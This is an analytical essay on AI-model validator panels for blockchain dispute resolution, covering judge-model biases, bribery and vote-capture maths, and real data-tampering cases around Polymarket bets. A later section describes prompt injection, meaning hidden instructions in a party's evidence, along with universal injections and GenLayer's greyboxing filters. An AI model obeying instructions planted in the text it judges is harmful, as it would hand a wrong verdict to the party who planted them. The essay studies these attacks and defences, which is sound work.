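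Testers therefore have to vary the input. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models as judges in legal disputes and reversed the order in which the parties appeared. Depending on the model, this changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Eight of the models significantly favoured one position in the order, but this didn't explain all the changes. Suppose reversing the order changes 30 verdicts out of 100. If the model favours whoever comes first in 16 of those disputes and whoever comes second in the other 14, it has almost no overall lean, even though the order decided all 30.

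Newer results on position bias are better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in any of the five general-purpose 2026 models it tested as judges. But answer length still swayed all five, and emotional tone and appeals to authority remained problems. The tasks also differ, so these results don't show that order no longer matters when two parties argue a case.

The same study found that the models tended to change their verdicts on the same cases. When researchers altered the emotional tone, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict changed. Some rewrites changed almost every model's verdict, while others changed almost none. A panel gives little protection against this, because a complaint that sways one validator's model will probably sway most of the others.

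The order of the parties' statements could have a similar effect on GenLayer, where every validator runs the prompt that the contract's author wrote and so gets the statements in the same order. The author could have each model judge the case in both orders and return "undetermined" if the verdicts differ. This would double the cost of a verdict, to perhaps ten cents.

Rewording the question can also affect the judgement, as the change of prompt in Kota's debate experiment suggests. Testers can check for this by asking both whether the article "meets the standard for publication" and whether it is "of publishable quality", provided the parties accept that the two phrases mean the same thing.

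When a tester changes names or other personal details in a dispute, the direction of the resulting verdict changes matters as much as their number. Suppose a tester runs 200 old disputes twice, describing the client first as a large company and then as a private individual. The verdict changes in 15 of them, and in 12 of those the client wins only when it is a company. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3.5% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of bias. An eight-to-seven split would suggest only that the model is unstable.

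### Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

If a dispute has a right answer and a model gives opposite verdicts on two equivalent versions of it, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A model that changes the winner in 58% of such cases is therefore wrong at least 29% of the time, averaged over both versions, and one that changes it in 11% is wrong at least 5.5% of the time. Changing the verdict is still a fault when there is no right answer, because the writer can fairly object to losing $500 over the order of two statements.

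Stability does not limit errors in this way. A model that always answers "refund" passes all these tests, and so does one that judges articles by word count.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured how well a verdict's stability predicts its accuracy. It tested four judge models on pairs of answers, with a reference verdict for each pair. When a model chose the same answer after the order was reversed, it matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time, so 31% to 40% of the stable verdicts were wrong by that standard. When a model changed its choice, its first verdict matched 47% to 51% of the time. A figure near half is expected there, since exactly one of two opposite choices can match the reference.

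Parties can reasonably reject an unstable verdict without knowing the right answer. To accept a stable one as correct, they need some other evidence.

### Hidden questions with known answers

A network could mix real cases with test cases that have known answers, without telling the validators which are which. For example, a tester could take an article that several editors have approved, change a figure so that the third paragraph contradicts the ninth, and submit it as a dispute over whether the article contradicts itself. The checked cases that Gao and colleagues use to set voters' pay could also serve as test cases.

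Because 50 test cases is a small sample, a panel that gets them all right could still have an error rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The score also applies only to the models that took the test, not to any that operators later switch to. Proof of execution can help by showing that the models that passed the test also judged the article.

The biggest assumption is that performance on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. This is somewhat plausible because judging an article requires a model to read the whole file, notice contradictions and apply the agreed definitions, and test cases can measure all three. A panel that misses a planted contradiction will probably miss real ones.

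Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones because they may not carry over to other kinds of question. Kota's panel did far better on factual questions about sports than on ones about companies, and spotting a false statistic probably differs even more from judging whether an argument is interesting. Testers can also plant only the faults they think of. If the models all prefer smooth, empty prose to a clumsy article with something new in it, testing them with factual errors won't reveal this.

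Testers can get somewhat closer to measuring how well a panel judges quality by asking it to compare an article with a damaged copy. Nearly every editor would prefer the original to a version with its paragraphs in random order, even if they disagreed about whether to print either. A panel that can't tell the two apart shouldn't be judging prose. But a panel that can may still have a very different standard for "publishable" than the client and the writer do.

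Test results also don't carry over to other cases if validators can recognise the tests. An operator might use an expensive model whenever a case resembles a test and a cheap one for everything else. Models may also remember old articles and their corrections from training, so testers need fresh material.

### Comparing the panel with qualified people

For questions of quality, the best available check is to compare the panel's verdicts with those of people whose judgement the parties would accept. Several editors could read the same files as the panel, without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The cases should be a random sample of real disputes, because a panel will look much better on articles that nobody would argue about.

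Here too, some of the agreement is luck: 68%, if the panel and an editor each accept 80% of articles. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above luck by the most that was possible. For a panel that agrees with the editor on 75% of articles, this is

(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22,

where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement.

Whether 0.22 is bad depends on how well the editors agree with each other. If they also score about 0.22, the panel matches an editor about as well as another editor would. If they score 0.7, the panel is missing something the editors can see. The sample also has to be large enough, because a panel that matches the editors' majority on 40 of 50 articles could have a true agreement rate from about 67% to 89%.

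The editors also have to come from the group the parties had in mind. Even then, they may share a prejudice with the models, for example against non-native English writers, in which case close agreement would only show that the panel reproduces that prejudice.

### What reversals on appeal reveal

A low reversal rate on appeal is good evidence of accuracy only if the people or models hearing the appeal judge better than the original panel and don't share its mistakes. GenLayer's appeals add more validators of the same kind, so it is doubtful that they meet these conditions.

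In the invented network described earlier, most models get the hard cases wrong. If every verdict from a panel of five went to 11 new models, they would reverse only about 1.5% of the verdicts, even though about 10% would be wrong. Two in five of the reversals would be mistakes, because the smaller panel had got those verdicts right by luck.

Real appeals are an even less reliable guide to the error rate, because the losing party decides whether to appeal. Suppose a network decides 1,000 cases, 40 losers appeal and 12 succeed. Appeals reverse 30% of the verdicts challenged and 1.2% of all verdicts, but neither figure is the error rate. Some of the losers who didn't appeal will have missed the deadline or been unable to afford the bond, and others will have expected additional models to agree with the first five.

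People would learn more about a network's reliability by reviewing a random sample of its verdicts, whether or not anyone appealed. If editors judged 100 articles without seeing the panel's verdicts and disagreed with 12 of them, the panel's error rate by their standard would probably be between 7% and 20%. At $30 an article, the reviews would cost $3,000, which a network that decided 10,000 such cases could cover by adding 30 cents to the price of each.

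## What happens when the voters can profit from the verdict?

A validator who would profit from a false verdict may vote for it on purpose. A review of past cases would come too late to help a writer who has already lost $500. UMA's human voters have had the same incentive for years, with much larger sums at stake.

### The minerals deal

In early 2025, Polymarket's users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market's odds of "yes" rose from 9% on 24 March to 100% a day later, although the two governments had reached no official agreement. Somebody had proposed "yes", which required a bond of only $750. Somebody else challenged it, and UMA's token holders voted for "yes".

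A "yes" share pays $1 if "yes" wins, so anyone who bought at 9 cents made about 11 times their money. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this tempts manipulators. Once the true answer is fairly clear, shares in the false one cost almost nothing, but a false verdict makes each worth $1.

Many users suspected a single large token holder. cryptonewz (2025) identifies the account as BornTooLate.eth, one of UMA's five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million tokens, and reports that it voted "yes". Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* claims that one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced the result. But 25% is far short of the 65% that UMA requires, so many other voters must have chosen "yes" too.

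Some of them may have believed it was the right answer, since UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. Others may have followed the large holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points out that people who are paid for voting with the majority may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed something else. UMA's votes are secret until the reveal, but its token holders argue about disputes on the chat platform Discord, and a large holder can announce its vote there.

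Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon but said this wasn't a "market failure" that would justify refunds. But Liu and colleagues call the result a security failure, because UMA's design has no independent check on a vote that goes wrong. The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions. That gives losing bettors some hope, but it depends on the company's discretion, which a trustless system is supposed to make unnecessary.

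### Voters with bets of their own

In May 2026 the Journal published an analysis of a year of Polymarket and blockchain data. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, at least one voter had money on the bet that UMA was deciding. Both figures are minimums, since a voter can also bet through an account that nobody has linked to them. But a voter with few tokens may not have affected the result, and the figures don't show that anybody voted against their own opinion.

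A few wallets hold most of the voting power. The Journal found that in most disputes, the ten largest wallets had more than half of the votes. *SoK* reports that the top five held 45.6% and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute if their owners agreed. Wallets aren't the same as people, though, since one person can own several and one service can vote for many people. UMA.rocks, for example, pools its members' tokens and lets a committee vote with them. It accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

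In April 2026 UMA.rocks dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations that he had manipulated markets. Scout denied this, but told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that this made him a better voter, because people without money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. Betting may lead voters to do more research, but a voter who has bet still makes money only if his side wins, whatever his research shows.

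James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote. Fry's denial is hard to test because the blockchain record looks the same whether a voter misread the rules or only pretended to.

On 3 July 2026, traders William Wood and Thomas Bush sued Polymarket in New York over the disputed bet on Strategy's bitcoin. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Strategy's filing showed it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 May and the 31 May deadline. The plaintiffs, who had bet on a sale and lost, say Polymarket then added a clarification requiring public confirmation by the deadline.

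The lawsuit accuses Polymarket, not UMA's voters, of breach of contract and deceptive practices. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* reports the plaintiffs' argument that Polymarket largely controls the outcomes itself because it wrote the rules, posted the clarification and accepted the result. Polymarket had not publicly responded when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* appeared in July, and the claims were still untested.

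Polymarket may soon depend less on UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new system can also take answers from Chainlink and other sources, and that new markets should move to it on 2 November. Whoever chooses the source for each market will then have some influence over the result.

### A bribe that costs nothing

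An attacker without tokens can try to bribe token holders. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin described a bribe that works without the briber having to pay it. He called it the P + epsilon attack, where P is the usual reward for voting with the majority and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the wind article is good, five validators vote on it, and each one who sides with the majority earns 20 cents. The client wants a refund anyway. She promises 21 cents to every validator who votes "refund" and loses, and nothing if "refund" wins. A validator's earnings are then:

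| Validator's vote | Most others vote "pay" | Most others vote "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | 20 cents | 0 |
| "Refund", without the promise | 0 | 20 cents |
| "Refund", with the promise | 21 cents | 20 cents |

With the promise, "refund" earns more in both columns. (If the other four split evenly, the validator's own vote decides the case, and either choice earns 20 cents.) A validator who cares only about money will therefore vote "refund". If all five do, "refund" wins and the client owes them nothing.

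The validators have to believe she would pay, and a smart contract can guarantee it. The contract holds her money, reads the votes once the validators reveal them, and pays any validator who qualifies. At most two of the five validators can be on the losing side, so she needs to lock up only 42 cents to get $500 back. If "refund" wins, the contract returns the 42 cents as well.

Heavier penalties make the attack more expensive to set up, but they don't prevent it. If each losing voter also forfeited a $10 stake, the client would have to promise $10.21 and lock up $20.42, and she would still pay nothing in the end. Without the $10 penalty, an appeal to 23 validators would raise the deposit from 42 cents to $2.31. Kleros pays jurors according to the final appeal, so a juror who accepts the bribe will lose money if a later panel votes honestly. But the client can make the same offer to every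 panel, including the last one.

The validators could also use the client's offer against her. If three of them vote "pay" and two vote "refund", the three earn their usual 20 cents, the two collect 21 cents each from the client, and the writer gets his money. None of them could earn more by switching sides. But five strangers would have to agree on who votes which way before voting closes, and the plan fails if one of the three has a side bet on "refund".

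If validators earned the same fee however they voted, the free bribe would be much less reliable. A validator who expected "refund" to win would gain nothing by voting for it, so even a slight preference for honesty would lead him to vote "pay". GenLayer's slashing rules help because they don't punish minority votes. The client could still offer cash for every "refund" vote, whichever side won. This bribe would cost her money, but perhaps not much, because a validator who risks no penalty may accept a few cents.

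Liu and colleagues propose a stronger defence. In their design, the stakes behind a winning vote stay locked for a while, and anyone can post a bond to have a trusted authority review the result. The authority takes the stakes of people who voted for an objectively wrong answer. A false vote can then lose money even when it wins, so the reasoning behind the free bribe no longer holds. The confiscated stakes compensate the people harmed by the verdict, but the verdict itself stands. However, the design relies on a trusted judge again, and it assumes that each dispute has a correct answer that voters can find from public evidence.

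### How many validators an attacker needs

An AI model has no bets of its own, but its operator may have bets that depend on the verdict. The operator controls the software that submits the vote. Unless the network requires proof that a particular model produced the answer, the operator can change "pay" to "refund" before sending it.

Suppose one attacker controls a fixed share of the validators in a large network, and the network draws its panels at random. The table shows how often the attacker's validators make up a majority of the panel:

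| Panel | Attacker has 30% | Attacker has 45% | Attacker has 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 validators | 16.3% | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| 11 validators | 7.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 23 validators | 2.1% | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| 1,001 validators | almost 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

For example, an attacker with 30% of the network gets at least three of the five seats 16.3% of the time. It gets exactly three 13.2% of the time, four 2.8% of the time and all five 0.2% of the time (figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

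Appeals to larger panels therefore protect the writer against an attacker who controls a minority of the network, but they help an attacker who controls a majority. If the attacker controls 55%, for example, the writer has a worse chance with an appeal to 11 new validators than he had with the first panel. The writer can't easily tell which kind of attacker he is facing.

Even a 30% share could be profitable for a company with many small disputes. If such a company refused to pay for 1,000 good articles at $500 each, it would win about 163 of the cases, worth $81,500, if nobody appealed. How much appeals would help depends on whether the original validators stay, and GenLayer's accounts differ on this. A captured verdict would survive an appeal to 11 new validators only 7.8% of the time. If the original five stayed and six joined them, it would survive 32% of the time, because the attacker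 would already have at least three of the six votes needed.

These figures assume that honest validators are always right. If each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, an attacker who controls 30% of the network gets a wrong verdict 38.9% of the time from a panel of five and 34.1% of the time from a panel of 11. Without the attacker, those panels would be wrong 5.8% and 1.2% of the time. If the attacker controls 37.5% of the network, half of all votes are wrong on average, and above that share, larger panels make wrong verdicts more likely. Lago's condition for GenLayer's network gives the same limit.

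### What a majority costs

Liu and colleagues give a simple rule for how much stake a vote needs. If a false verdict would earn an attacker π, and he needs a share α of the stake to control the vote, the total stake must be at least

π / α.

The total stake must be large enough that an attacker risks at least as much as he could gain. With UMA's 65% threshold, that means a stake of $769 for a gain of $500, and about $10.8 million for a gain of $7 million.

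The same money can't protect several disputes at once unless the network accounts for the overlap. If $769 backs ten disputes over $500 each, an attacker with 65% of that stake could win all ten and gain $5,000 while risking only $500. Liu and colleagues therefore add up each voter's obligations across all disputes and postpone some of them if the total exceeds the voter's stake.

Honest voters also need enough pay to cover the work of checking the evidence. The researchers simulated their system with past data from Polymarket and UMA. For 99% of the markets that the system accepted, the reward needed was at most about $20 when checking was cheap, about $120 in the main scenario and under $500 when checking was expensive. Polymarket's larger markets can bear these costs, but $120 is nearly a quarter of the writer's fee.

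UMA relies on a looser version of the same argument, that a false verdict would lower the price of the attacker's tokens. But the attacker loses only the drop in value, so if he spends $10 million on tokens that then fall by 20%, the attack costs him $2 million plus fees.

The fall in price also hurts honest holders and doesn't help the people who lost their bets. *SoK* warns that a successful attack could make the next one cheaper by lowering the token's price.

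Delegation can lower the cost of bribery further. A committee that votes with other people's tokens loses little of its own money when the token price falls, so bribing its members may cost far less than the tokens are worth. The same would apply to a company that ran AI validators for many investors.

If GenLayer's network had 1,000 honest validators, an attacker would have to add 429 more to control 30% of the total. At the minimum stake of 42,000 GEN each, they would require about 18 million GEN. To reach 55%, he would need 1,223 validators and about 51 million GEN. Nobody could reliably price these amounts while the token wasn't trading.

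### Letting a fixed model answer first

Gensyn, which is developing its own AI oracle, proposes a way to make buying votes less useful. A model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it only with a large supermajority. The network fixes the model and its prompt before betting opens, so that nobody's bets can affect the answer. Gensyn calls this credible neutrality. People who propose answers on UMA lack this neutrality, because they can see how much money is on each side and may have placed bets themselves.

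Suppose the model's first answer is wrong with probability ε, and voters need a share α of the votes to overturn it. An attacker controls some of the votes, and everybody else votes for the truth.

- If the first answer is right, the attacker has to overturn it, so he needs a share of at least α.
- If the first answer is wrong, he only has to prevent the others from correcting it. He can do this with any share above 1 − α, because the others then have less than α.

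Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by taking 1 minus the share it requires, and multiplies this by the probability that the attacker gets the opportunity. The result is (1 − ε)(1 − α) for overturning a right answer and εα for protecting a wrong one. The system's vulnerability is the larger of the two:

max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

A higher threshold makes right answers harder to overturn but wrong answers easier to protect. The best threshold is therefore the one that makes the two values equal:

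(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα

1 − ε − α + εα = εα

α = 1 − ε

The vulnerability at this threshold is ε(1 − ε). If the model is wrong 5% of the time, overturning its answer should take 95% of the votes, and the vulnerability is 4.75%. If it is wrong 17% of the time, as the majority vote was in Kota's experiment, the threshold should be 83%, and the vulnerability is 14.1%.

If the attacker could influence the first answer, the designer would have to prepare for both extremes. A first answer that was always wrong would give a vulnerability of α, and one that was always right would give 1 − α. The best compromise would be a threshold of 50%, which gives a vulnerability of 50% in both cases. Gensyn uses this argument to explain UMA's weakness, although it treats UMA as a simple majority vote and ignores the 65% rule.

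The vulnerability score is not the chance that an attack will succeed. That chance depends on the attacker's share of the votes. For a yes-or-no question, it works out as follows:

| Attacker's share | Simple majority vote | 95% to overturn, model wrong 5% of the time | 83% to overturn, model wrong 17% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 5% | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
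| 90% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

Gensyn's rule is much better than a simple majority against an attacker with 60% of the votes, but worse against one with 30%. That trade-off is probably worth making for a network like UMA, where the owners of 13 wallets could decide any vote. In the minerals market, a model that had read the news would probably have answered "no", and a holder with 25% of the votes would have needed many allies to overturn that answer. But if the model had answered "yes" by mistake, the same holder could have blocked the correction alone.

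The score also makes the scheme look better than it is. Suppose a coin toss gives the first answer and overturning it takes half the votes. The vulnerability is then 25%, half the figure for a system without a neutral first answer. Yet an attacker with more than half the votes would still win every time.

### When the assumptions fail

Gensyn's calculation assumes that every honest voter takes part. Suppose the threshold is 95% of the votes cast, but the holders of only half the honest tokens vote. An attacker can then protect a wrong answer with 2.6% of all tokens instead of 5%. If the threshold is 95% of all staked tokens, a wrong answer will survive whenever the holders of more than 5% of the tokens don't vote, even without an attacker.

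Honest voters also have to agree on the truth. In the dispute over the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, 87% of the voting tokens were on one side. A majority of that size could overturn a model's answer under the 83% rule but not under the 95% rule, and a model becomes harder to correct as people come to believe it is more accurate.

People can probably also influence the model's answer. Fixing the model in advance prevents later changes, but whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt could place a bet afterwards. Fixing the model also gives attackers time to run it on hundreds of open questions, find ones it is likely to get wrong, and buy cheap shares in those wrong answers. False evidence is a separate danger, which Gensyn leaves for later work.

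The average error rate is a poor guide to setting the threshold because error rates vary by subject. Kota's panel was wrong on about 7% of sports questions but 42% of questions about companies. If the threshold were 83% for every subject, an attacker with slightly more than 17% of the votes would win 42% of the company questions, provided that he profited from whichever wrong answer the panel gave.

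Gensyn acknowledges that models make predictable mistakes and recommends testing them on questions with known outcomes. It also suggests using the model's confidence, if accurate, to set the share of votes needed to overturn its answer to each question. On Kota's questions, unanimous verdicts with high confidence were right about 98% of the time, so overturning one would take 98% of the votes. Split verdicts were right about 58% of the time, so overturning one would take only 58%. The model's answer would then give little extra protection in the cases where voters are most likely to disagree.

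Gensyn's calculation is more favourable when there are many wrong answers and the attacker has to commit to one in advance. If a model is wrong 17% of the time but spreads its mistakes evenly over four wrong answers, each one comes up only 4.25% of the time. The best threshold rises to about 95%, and the vulnerability falls from 14.1% to 4.0%. This doesn't help in the $500 dispute, which has only one wrong answer if it has a right answer.

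Without a right answer, ε has no meaning. Gensyn accepts this, and cites the argument over Zelensky's suit as a question where somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. The client and the writer could agree that the right answer is whatever most editors would say. Suppose 60% of editors would print the article, the model's answer is "refund", and the honest voters split the same way as the editors. The writer needs 83% of the votes to overturn the model's answer but gets only 60%, so he loses the $500 even though nobody bought a vote and most voters sided with him. On questions that divide people this evenly, a high threshold in practice leaves the decision to one model, and to whoever chose it and wrote its prompt.

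## How can AI validators be misled without buying votes?

Adding honest validators to a network makes it more expensive to buy votes but not to mislead a panel, because every member judges the same material. An attacker who can change what the models read needs no stake, and one false document works as well on 1,001 validators as on five.

### The map and the sensor

In November 2025, Polymarket's users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket relied on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, to settle the bet. On 15 November the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, which disappeared after the bet resolved, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker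 altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some bettors stood to make a 33,000% profit.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms the edit, calls it unauthorised and apologises for it, but doesn't confirm a motive or mention betting. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that an unnamed source said he had been fired. It gives no evidence that he had bet on the market or that a bettor had paid him. The timing is also unclear, because 404 Media puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, while ISW dates the edit to the following night.

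Polymarket settled bets on Paris's daily high temperature using evidence from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the temperature reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on 6 April 2026 and then fell back. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on 15 April. Bets on the two markets totalled about $1.4 million. One user won $14,000 on the first day, and another made over $20,000 on the second.

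The spikes are on record, and Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Nobody had confirmed the cause of the spikes when Kennedy and colleagues wrote. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance at the airport, told The Straits Times that somebody had manipulated the data. Members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer.

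If GenLayer's network had settled the Paris bets, each of the five validators would have downloaded the 22°C reading and voted for it. An appeal would have added six more validators, who would have read the same number. None would have made a mistake, because the station did report 22°C. Allen and colleagues write that a source's trustworthiness can often stand in for that of its data. Météo-France and ISW are both serious organisations, but a weather station built for air traffic isn't designed to withstand tampering by gamblers. ISW never agreed to settle bets, and told 404 Media that it strongly objects to the practice.

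### More sources, or more time

Polymarket moved its Paris temperature bets to a station at Le Bourget Airport on 19 April, but they still depended on a single thermometer. A contract could instead use the middle reading from three stations. If the stations showed 18°C, 18.2°C and 21.9°C, the result would be 18.2°C, and an attacker would have to tamper with two stations to change it much.

Using several sources has drawbacks even when nobody cheats. Stations in different places give different readings, so the contract no longer pays out on the temperature at a particular airport. Gensyn accepts that a single source may be more accurate when everyone acts in good faith, and that reading several costs more. The sources also have to be separate, because three weather websites that all repeat the reading from Charles de Gaulle rely on the same thermometer.

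Maps are harder to combine, because honest mapmakers disagree about where the front line is. Responsible Statecraft reports that bettors were also suspicious of an October edition of ISW's map, which showed a Russian advance in the city of Kupiansk that two rival maps did not show. A contract that required two of the three maps to agree would have ignored that advance, whether it was false or ISW had noticed it first. News reports can also be unreliable. a16z crypto points out that planting a false story in a major outlet is expensive but may be feasible in a smaller one.

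Waiting is sometimes easier than adding sources. ISW removed the false advance before its staff began their normal work on 16 November. It now posts one note on the map while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. A contract that waited for the second note would probably have avoided the false edit, but with a day's delay. GenLayer's 30-minute appeal window would probably have been too short for anyone to correct the map.

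In the dispute over the $500 article, one party may control the evidence. If the contract requires validators to read the client's guidelines on her own website, she can add a requirement for four interviews after the writer delivers. All five models will then correctly find that he did only two. The parties can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the guidelines in the contract when they sign, so that any later change can be detected.

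### When the evidence contains instructions

The parties write some of the text that the models read, which gives them an opening for prompt injection, hiding text in the evidence to change a model's answer. This can work because a language model receives the contract's question and the parties' evidence as one stretch of text. The model has learned to follow instructions, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the contract author's instructions from those hidden in the evidence.

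GenLayer doesn't claim to have solved the problem of attacks that mislead validators. Its *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* (January 2026) predicts that such attacks are "here to stay" unless the basic design of language models changes. The company's main defence is to use a panel of several models. Its *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* (2024) argues that fooling three models out of five is harder than fooling one, and its *Optimistic Democracy* (2025) claims that an attack's chance of success "drops dramatically" against several models.

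How far it drops depends on how often an injected text fools one model and how often the same text also fools the others. Neither article gives either figure. The table compares two invented cases in which a text fools any one model 20% of the time. In the middle column, the models' weaknesses are unrelated. In the last column, one text in ten fools every model, and the rest fool each model independently about 11% of the time.

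| Models voting | Panel fooled, unrelated weaknesses | Panel fooled, some texts fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| 23 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

An appeal nearly eliminates successful attacks when the validators' weaknesses are unrelated, but when they share weaknesses, the attacker's success rate stays at 10% or higher however many validators there are. If a text misleads more than half of all models, a panel does worse than a single judge.

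GenLayer acknowledges that attackers have found universal injections, which "successfully break all LLMs", and that they might find more. GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* lists the random selection of validators as one protection, because an attacker can't predict which models will judge the case. But random selection doesn't help against a text that works on every model, since the attack will succeed whichever validators are chosen.

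GenLayer also advises contract writers, in *Prompt Injection*, to accept as little text from users as possible, restrict the answers a model may give, and consider human review for critical decisions. Restricting users' text works well for a bet on the weather, where users don't need to write anything. It doesn't work for the $500 article, because the models have to read the article to judge it, and its writer has a reason to mislead them in order to be paid.

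Restricting the answers limits the damage. If the contract accepts only "pay" or "refund", injected text can't make it send the money to a stranger. But a dishonest writer only needs the answer "pay", which the contract has to permit. Human review would catch many crude attempts, but the parties were trying to avoid paying for an editor's time.

Allen and colleagues argue that guardrails around a model's inputs and outputs will be inadequate as AI agents gain more access to other systems. They recommend protecting the whole system, for example by authenticating the data that goes into it. Authentication would stop an outsider from tampering with the case file, but it wouldn't stop a party to the dispute, such as the writer, from hiding something in his own article, because the article really does come from him.

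The opposing party may be the best guard against hidden text. The client has $500 at stake and can search the file before the models see it, if the procedure gives her the exact file and enough time. A contract could also make the writer forfeit the fee if she finds some. Somebody would then have to decide whether the text was an attack, which is easy when it is invisible on the page and harder when the article is about prompt injection.

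### Greyboxing

GenLayer adds its own defence, called greyboxing. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* explains the name: an attacker knows that each validator uses a language model, but not which one will handle a given request, how the operator has set it up, or what filters the text passes through first. An attack that works on one validator might therefore fail on the next.

Each operator has to arrange its own defences. GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* says that "bundled presets can be attacked", and suggests using different models, randomising their settings and modifying prompts. The software includes some ready-made filters. For text, they remove invisible characters, tidy the spacing and convert variant forms of a letter to a standard one. For images, they can add noise or recompress the file.

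These text filters can stop tricks that rely on unusual characters, but they wouldn't change an instruction written in plain English. The 2024 article described more ambitious steps, such as paraphrasing the text before the model reads it and rejecting passages that look statistically unlike normal language. The ready-made filters don't include these steps, but an operator can still program them.

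Paraphrasing would also be a poor fit for disputes about an article's quality, because the validator's model would be judging another model's prose, and a clumsy article might come out smooth. Image filters have a similar drawback in Collective Memory's cases, because noise and compression may erase the fine traces that reveal a forged photograph. Greyboxing is better suited to questions where only the facts in the text matter.

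GenLayer claims that filters make attacks "exponentially more difficult", but its description of greyboxing cites no independent test and gives no measured success rate, so there is little basis for judging the claim. The company was considering a public contest to break the Wizard of Coin contract on its test network, along with challenges for researchers. Such a contest could show how often attacks succeed if GenLayer published the successful attacks and the number of attempts.

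Operators may also lack a good reason to install strong filters, because they can lose money for disagreeing with the majority as well as for missing deadlines. GenLayer warns that using too weak a model can lead to missed rewards or slashing, and the January announcement ties rewards and penalties to whether a validator voted with the majority. If one validator's filter catches an injection that the other four miss, that validator votes "refund", the others vote "pay", and the validator with the better filter receives the penalty under those rules.

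### The better-written case

A party can sway the models without hiding anything. For example, the client might submit a confident, well-organised complaint of 900 words, while the writer, working in his second language, replies with three awkward sentences. Gensyn states that models tend to side with whichever framing sounds more confident, but gives no data.

Better evidence comes from the five judge models from 2026, which tended to change their verdicts on the same cases when researchers altered the emotional tone. This shows that different models can share a weakness for the same piece of writing. But injection is a different kind of attack, and those results don't show how well it carries over between models.

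No filter can remove persuasion, because the parties are there to argue. A contract can set the same word limit for both sides and require them to fill in a form, with one box for each alleged fault and a quotation from the article as proof. The form leaves less room for style, but it also makes it harder to explain a fault that runs through the whole piece, such as a dull argument. Cheap AI writing tools may narrow the gap in writing skill more than any rule, because the writer can ask a model to turn three sentences into a proper reply.

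### Renting the same few models

The majority can also shift when nobody is attacking. Suppose 40% of validators rent the same commercial model, which would vote to pay for a borderline article. Another 20% run other models that would also vote to pay, and the remaining 40% would vote against. A random panel of five, deciding by majority, would pay the writer 68% of the time. The commercial model's company then releases a slightly stricter version that votes against payment. Only 20% of validators would still vote to pay, and the writer's chance falls to 6%.

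A provider's content policy could have a similar effect. A model that declines to discuss graphic violence might refuse to assess a video of a bombed school, which Collective Memory might send. If enough operators rent that model, the panel may be unable to decide the case. An outage at a popular provider could also change which models make up the majority, because GenLayer's standard software switches to another model when a provider is overloaded.

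GenLayer doesn't appear to have published figures on which models its validators run. In January 2026, it wrote that it still needed to work on a way for validators to report this for each transaction. Validators had until then been using subsidised models from a few partner companies. By June, GenLayer listed five providers that offered validators free credits. Validators using different providers may still run the same model, because two of the five advertise Llama and Qwen models, and an open model gives much the same judgments whichever company hosts it.

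The setup instructions may narrow the choice further. To switch on one of the two built-in strategies, an operator copies a supplied configuration and checks a log, which should show DeepSeek V3.2 answering through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. Operators who follow these steps without changing anything will probably all send text to the same model first. The page encourages them to experiment, and some surely will, but an attacker preparing a text would still have an obvious model to target first.

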